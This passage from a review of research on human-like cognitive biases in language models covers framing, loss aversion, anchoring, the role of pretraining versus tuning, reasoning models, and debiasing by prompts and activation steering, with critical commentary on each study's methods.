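The coin tosses are a stronger exception. A model can work out the chance of tails by following a procedure in text, but it has no such easy procedure for producing randomness or deciding how much risk to accept. GPT-4's results fit a division between tasks with and without such a procedure better than a division between beliefs and preferences. The fit isn't perfect, since the question about beads has a simple rule and GPT-4 got it wrong every time.

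### Too erratic to show a bias

A weak model can seem unbiased because its answers are too inconsistent to show a pattern. Suppose a change of wording shifts a model's choices by 60 percentage points when it follows the question, but it answers at random in half of its calls. The measured shift is then only 30 points. With 30 calls per version, Chen and colleagues needed a shift of about 33 points for a significant result, so they would miss this bias more often than not. They would easily find it in a model that always followed the question, because the measured shift would be the full 60 points.

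GPT-3.5 fits this description. When the contents of the urn were unknown, it often lost track of the number of balls, while GPT-4 showed clear ambiguity aversion.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) found a similar progression across several generations of models. Of its 200 questions, 150 were new variants of the three cognitive reflection puzzles and 50 were "semantic illusions", which contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The researchers sorted the replies into correct answers, intuitive ones (the tempting mistake) and atypical ones (any other mistake).

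| Models | Most common kind of reply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early models such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 | Atypical | 80.8% |
| GPT-3's "davinci" models | Intuitive | 84.5% |
| ChatGPT | Correct | 79.5% |
| GPT-4 | Correct | 97% |

Human-like errors therefore rose and then fell. A model needs some ability to make these errors, since the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle requires subtracting $1 from $1.10. The last of the GPT-3 models, text-davinci-003, had enough arithmetic to do better on such puzzles, as it got them all right when the researchers removed the phrase "more than". It also had the factual knowledge behind every semantic illusion, but still gave the tempting answer to 72% of them.

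Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, another version of this research, call the behaviour of ChatGPT and GPT-4 "hyperrational". That description fits their answers to cognitive reflection puzzles, on which GPT-4 also made no errors when Chen and colleagues used the textbook wording, but it doesn't fit GPT-4's answers about coin tosses.

On this account, some of GPT-4's biases appear at a middle level of capability and disappear in better models. The card task could be an example, since recent reasoning models solve most versions of it. But the account predicts less bias only on tasks that have a correct answer, so it gives no reason to expect better models to stop preferring known odds to unknown ones.

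Inconsistency also can't explain all of the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the Wharton study, GPT-3.5 made the error in the Linda problem in only 8.5% of calls, far less often than if it had answered at random. Coin tosses should be random, and GPT-3.5 came closer to a fair coin because its probabilities for the next word were more even, which would be a weakness in most other tasks.

### Copying what people do

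A model that is better at picking up patterns in human text might also pick up more human preferences. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy behaviour described in a prompt.

The experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The models were told that the two had the same value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a guaranteed amount of one currency. When the guaranteed amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants followed the human preference, taking the guaranteed amount when it was in the favoured currency but not when it was in the other. When it was only 5, half the value of the lottery, 17% did so.

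In a second experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits, because 12 is more than 11. The models copied the supposed preference about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's written answers drew the false conclusion every time.

The third experiment tested loss aversion. The models read about an invented study in which people accepted or rejected coin-toss bets with a possible win of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. The models then decided whether to accept the same bets. Their decisions were summarised by λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o had an average λ of 1.26 when the study had 10,583 participants and 1.22 when it had 43. After reading about people who sought gains, its λ was 1.07 for both sample sizes. Qwen's λ moved much further, from about 0.94 to 1.74,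 and sample size made almost no difference to it either.

Finally, the models read the abstracts of real papers that treat loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper and 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion. It was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.52 after the full text of that same paper. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models.

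The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", so a model that followed the paper was also following instructions. Reading a paper in a prompt also differs from training on it. Because the study included no weaker models, it can't show that copying increases with capability.

Bini and colleagues provide better evidence, because they told models to act as rational investors, gave them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human choices, and asked them to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about risk, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points compared with the rational-investor instruction alone. The share of human-like answers rose by about 20 points, though that change was only borderline significant. Describing a mistake can evidently make a model more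 likely to make it, even when the prompt warns against it.

But copying people can't explain why models sometimes shift in the opposite direction. GPT-4's reversed anchoring in the Wharton study is one example, and newer models show several more.

### What tuning adds and what pretraining plants

A model could acquire human-like biases during pretraining or when developers later train it to follow instructions. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three biases.

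The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to a guaranteed outcome. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair only multiplies the chances in the first by four, so expected utility theory requires the same choice both times. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but is invalid. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

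The bias score is the share of target answers when the biasing feature is present minus the share when it is absent, so 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction. In the table, arrows lead from each pretrained model to its tuned version. GPT-3 has two tuned versions, the first with instruction tuning and the second with RLHF as well.

| Bias | Mistral 7B | T5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
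| Certainty effect | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.01 → 0.26 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Decoy effect, expensive target | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.02 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.13 → −0.02 |
| Decoy effect, cheap target | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.17 → −0.08 → 0.08 |

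The certainty effect and belief bias grew in every family, while the decoy results were mixed. However, a pretrained model can score near zero without reasoning well. For example, a model that calls every argument valid scores zero because its answers never change. The researchers also read the tuned models' written answers, but compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers for the pretrained models. Tuning may therefore have revealed some biases rather than created them.

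Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They trained each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction data. They repeated this with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases. If the instruction data cause the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes them, the similarity should be between models with the same pretrained base.

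The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers grouped the models in different ways and scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that models resemble others in their group more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

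Even 0.104 is a low score, so much of the variation between models comes from something else. "Pretraining" is also a broad label here, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text. All the models are small and old, and the main experiment tuned only a small set of added parameters.

The two studies are compatible. Before tuning, neither OLMo nor T5 showed much belief bias on valid arguments. After tuning, T5's score rose to 0.50 and OLMo's fell to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models stayed biased in the same direction as their base model. Tuning seems to bring out a tendency whose direction was set in pretraining.

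Bini and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models have more human-like preferences partly because they rely more on RLHF, but they did not test this. RLHF doesn't easily explain the effect of size, since models of the same generation go through similar training. Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, for example, have similar designs and training data. Ge and colleagues compared open models at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect of preference training on risky choices.

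It is even harder to blame RLHF alone for errors on questions that have a correct answer. OpenAI used RLHF on text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, yet text-davinci-003 usually fell for Hagendorff and Fabi's trick questions and GPT-4 almost never did. RLHF could still matter more for preferences, where human raters have no correct answer to check against. It also made GPT-4's confidence less well calibrated.

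### Does longer reasoning help?

If models give biased answers because they answer too quickly, more reasoning should reduce the bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested this on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Within each family, it compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one or, for GPT-5.1, the same model with reasoning switched on and off. It used 30 vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' dataset, five for each of six biases. Kraishan set reasoning limits ranging from 0 to 8,192 tokens and collected ten answers for each combination, for a total of 12,350 calls.

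The reasoning models were no less biased than the comparison models. Their answers shifted slightly more in all four families, by an average of 0.031 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.157, 95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Typical shifts were around 0.25, so a useful improvement on questions like these is unlikely.

Bias also didn't reliably fall as a model wrote more reasoning, but this part of the test covered only a narrow range. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned more as the limit rose, and it averaged just 620 tokens, about a page of text, at the highest limit.

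The direction of the shifts was more surprising. In the table, a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | −0.035 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course of action) were reversed on average in all seven models. But each bias had only five vignettes, so a single unusual one can change the result. Results varied so much across the loss-aversion vignettes that even an average of −0.586 was not significant.

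Kraishan counts a shift in either direction as bias, on the grounds that the changed feature should be irrelevant. That assumption is doubtful for loss aversion. As Kraishan notes, someone who maximised expected value would make the same choices, so the largest "bias" in the table could be correct behaviour. Reasoning that moved a model further towards maximising expected value would then be counted as more bias.

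These results are consistent with the findings that reasoning models come closer to expected value when choosing between gambles and that they judged their own accuracy better in LifeEval. In those tasks, a model has something to calculate. When a model must decide what share of a budget to allocate without being told what each share would achieve, there is no correct figure to find, however long it reasons.

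### What happens when researchers try to correct a bias

Attempts to remove a bias also provide evidence about its cause. If a model answers correctly once it is given a hint, it already had the ability and failed to use it. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* with 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence. One prompt asked the model to define cognitive bias and look for examples in the decision. Another named the bias the question was meant to trigger.

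| Model | Question alone | General warning | Specific bias named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.2% correct | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 44.4% | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.4% | 43.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-4 more than doubled its score when the prompt named the bias, so it could reach the right answer to many of these questions but did not do so without that help. However, naming the bias reveals which answer to avoid. The prompts also asked for a definition and an analysis, so some of the gain may come from the extra writing. Because every question contained a trap, the test couldn't show whether a warning leads models to see biases where there are none.

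A user also won't usually know which bias to name. When GPT-4o had to identify the bias, it named the exact one for 65% of the questions and a synonym or broader category for another 15%.

General instructions to be rational had much less effect. When Bini and colleagues told their twelve models to act as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference-based questions and 3.3 points on belief-based ones. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference-based questions and had no significant effect on belief-based ones. The models' human-like preferences seem to be more than a role they adopt by default, because assigning them a different role changed their answers so little.

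Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help either, at least on the three risk questions where the researchers tried it. This counts against the idea that models err only because they lack a procedure. But the procedure requires a utility function, and the researchers specified only that it should be concave, so the degree of caution was still left to each model.

The researchers also argue that the rational-investor instruction works by making models reason more analytically, because with it the models more often labelled their reasoning as analytical, and answers with this label were more often rational. But the answer format had the models write the label after the choice, so the label can't have influenced the choice and may only describe it.

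Solved examples can improve a model's answers more than instructions do. Asking text-davinci-003 to think step by step raised its score on the cognitive reflection puzzles from about 5% to 18%. When Hagendorff and Fabi instead put 45 solved examples in the prompt, the model got 77.5% of all their questions right, almost as many as ChatGPT. The cognitive reflection puzzles are very similar to each other, so the model may have learned a trick for each type, but its answers to the more varied semantic illusions also improved.

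Kraishan tested whether one extra instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, changed anchoring. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average (about 9%), and the result just missed significance (p = 0.057). The direction is still informative, because repeating the number should have strengthened anchoring if the effect came simply from having the number nearby in the text.

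Yechiam and Tarabeih also reduced copying by changing the task's layout. When GPT-4o decided on all the coin-toss bets together instead of one by one, it followed the human example only when the possible win and loss were equal, in which case copying cost nothing on average. Seeing the bets side by side may have made it easier to compare their values.

Warnings can also backfire. Huang and colleagues compared prompts that discouraged a bias with prompts that encouraged it. Discouraging a preference for the first option improved their measure of independence from position by 40.5%. Warning against judgement biases such as anchoring lowered accuracy by 4.4%. A model can fairly directly follow an instruction to ignore the order of a list, but a warning about unreliable shortcuts doesn't give it the right estimate.

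The same researchers then applied a method called activation steering to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They recorded each model's internal activity after prompts that encouraged a shortcut and after matching prompts that questioned it. They used the difference to calculate a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to the bias, and partly removed that direction while the model answered. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

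The two sets of prompts differed in whether they told the model to trust a shortcut, so the direction may represent that instruction rather than the bias itself. But steering reduced biased answers, so the direction has some connection with how the models produce them. Llama lost almost none of its general ability, while steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. Whatever produces these biases in Qwen may overlap with something the model needs for ordinary tasks. The loss could also come from the method, because judgement biases required stronger steering, and in earlier layers, than a preference for the first option did.
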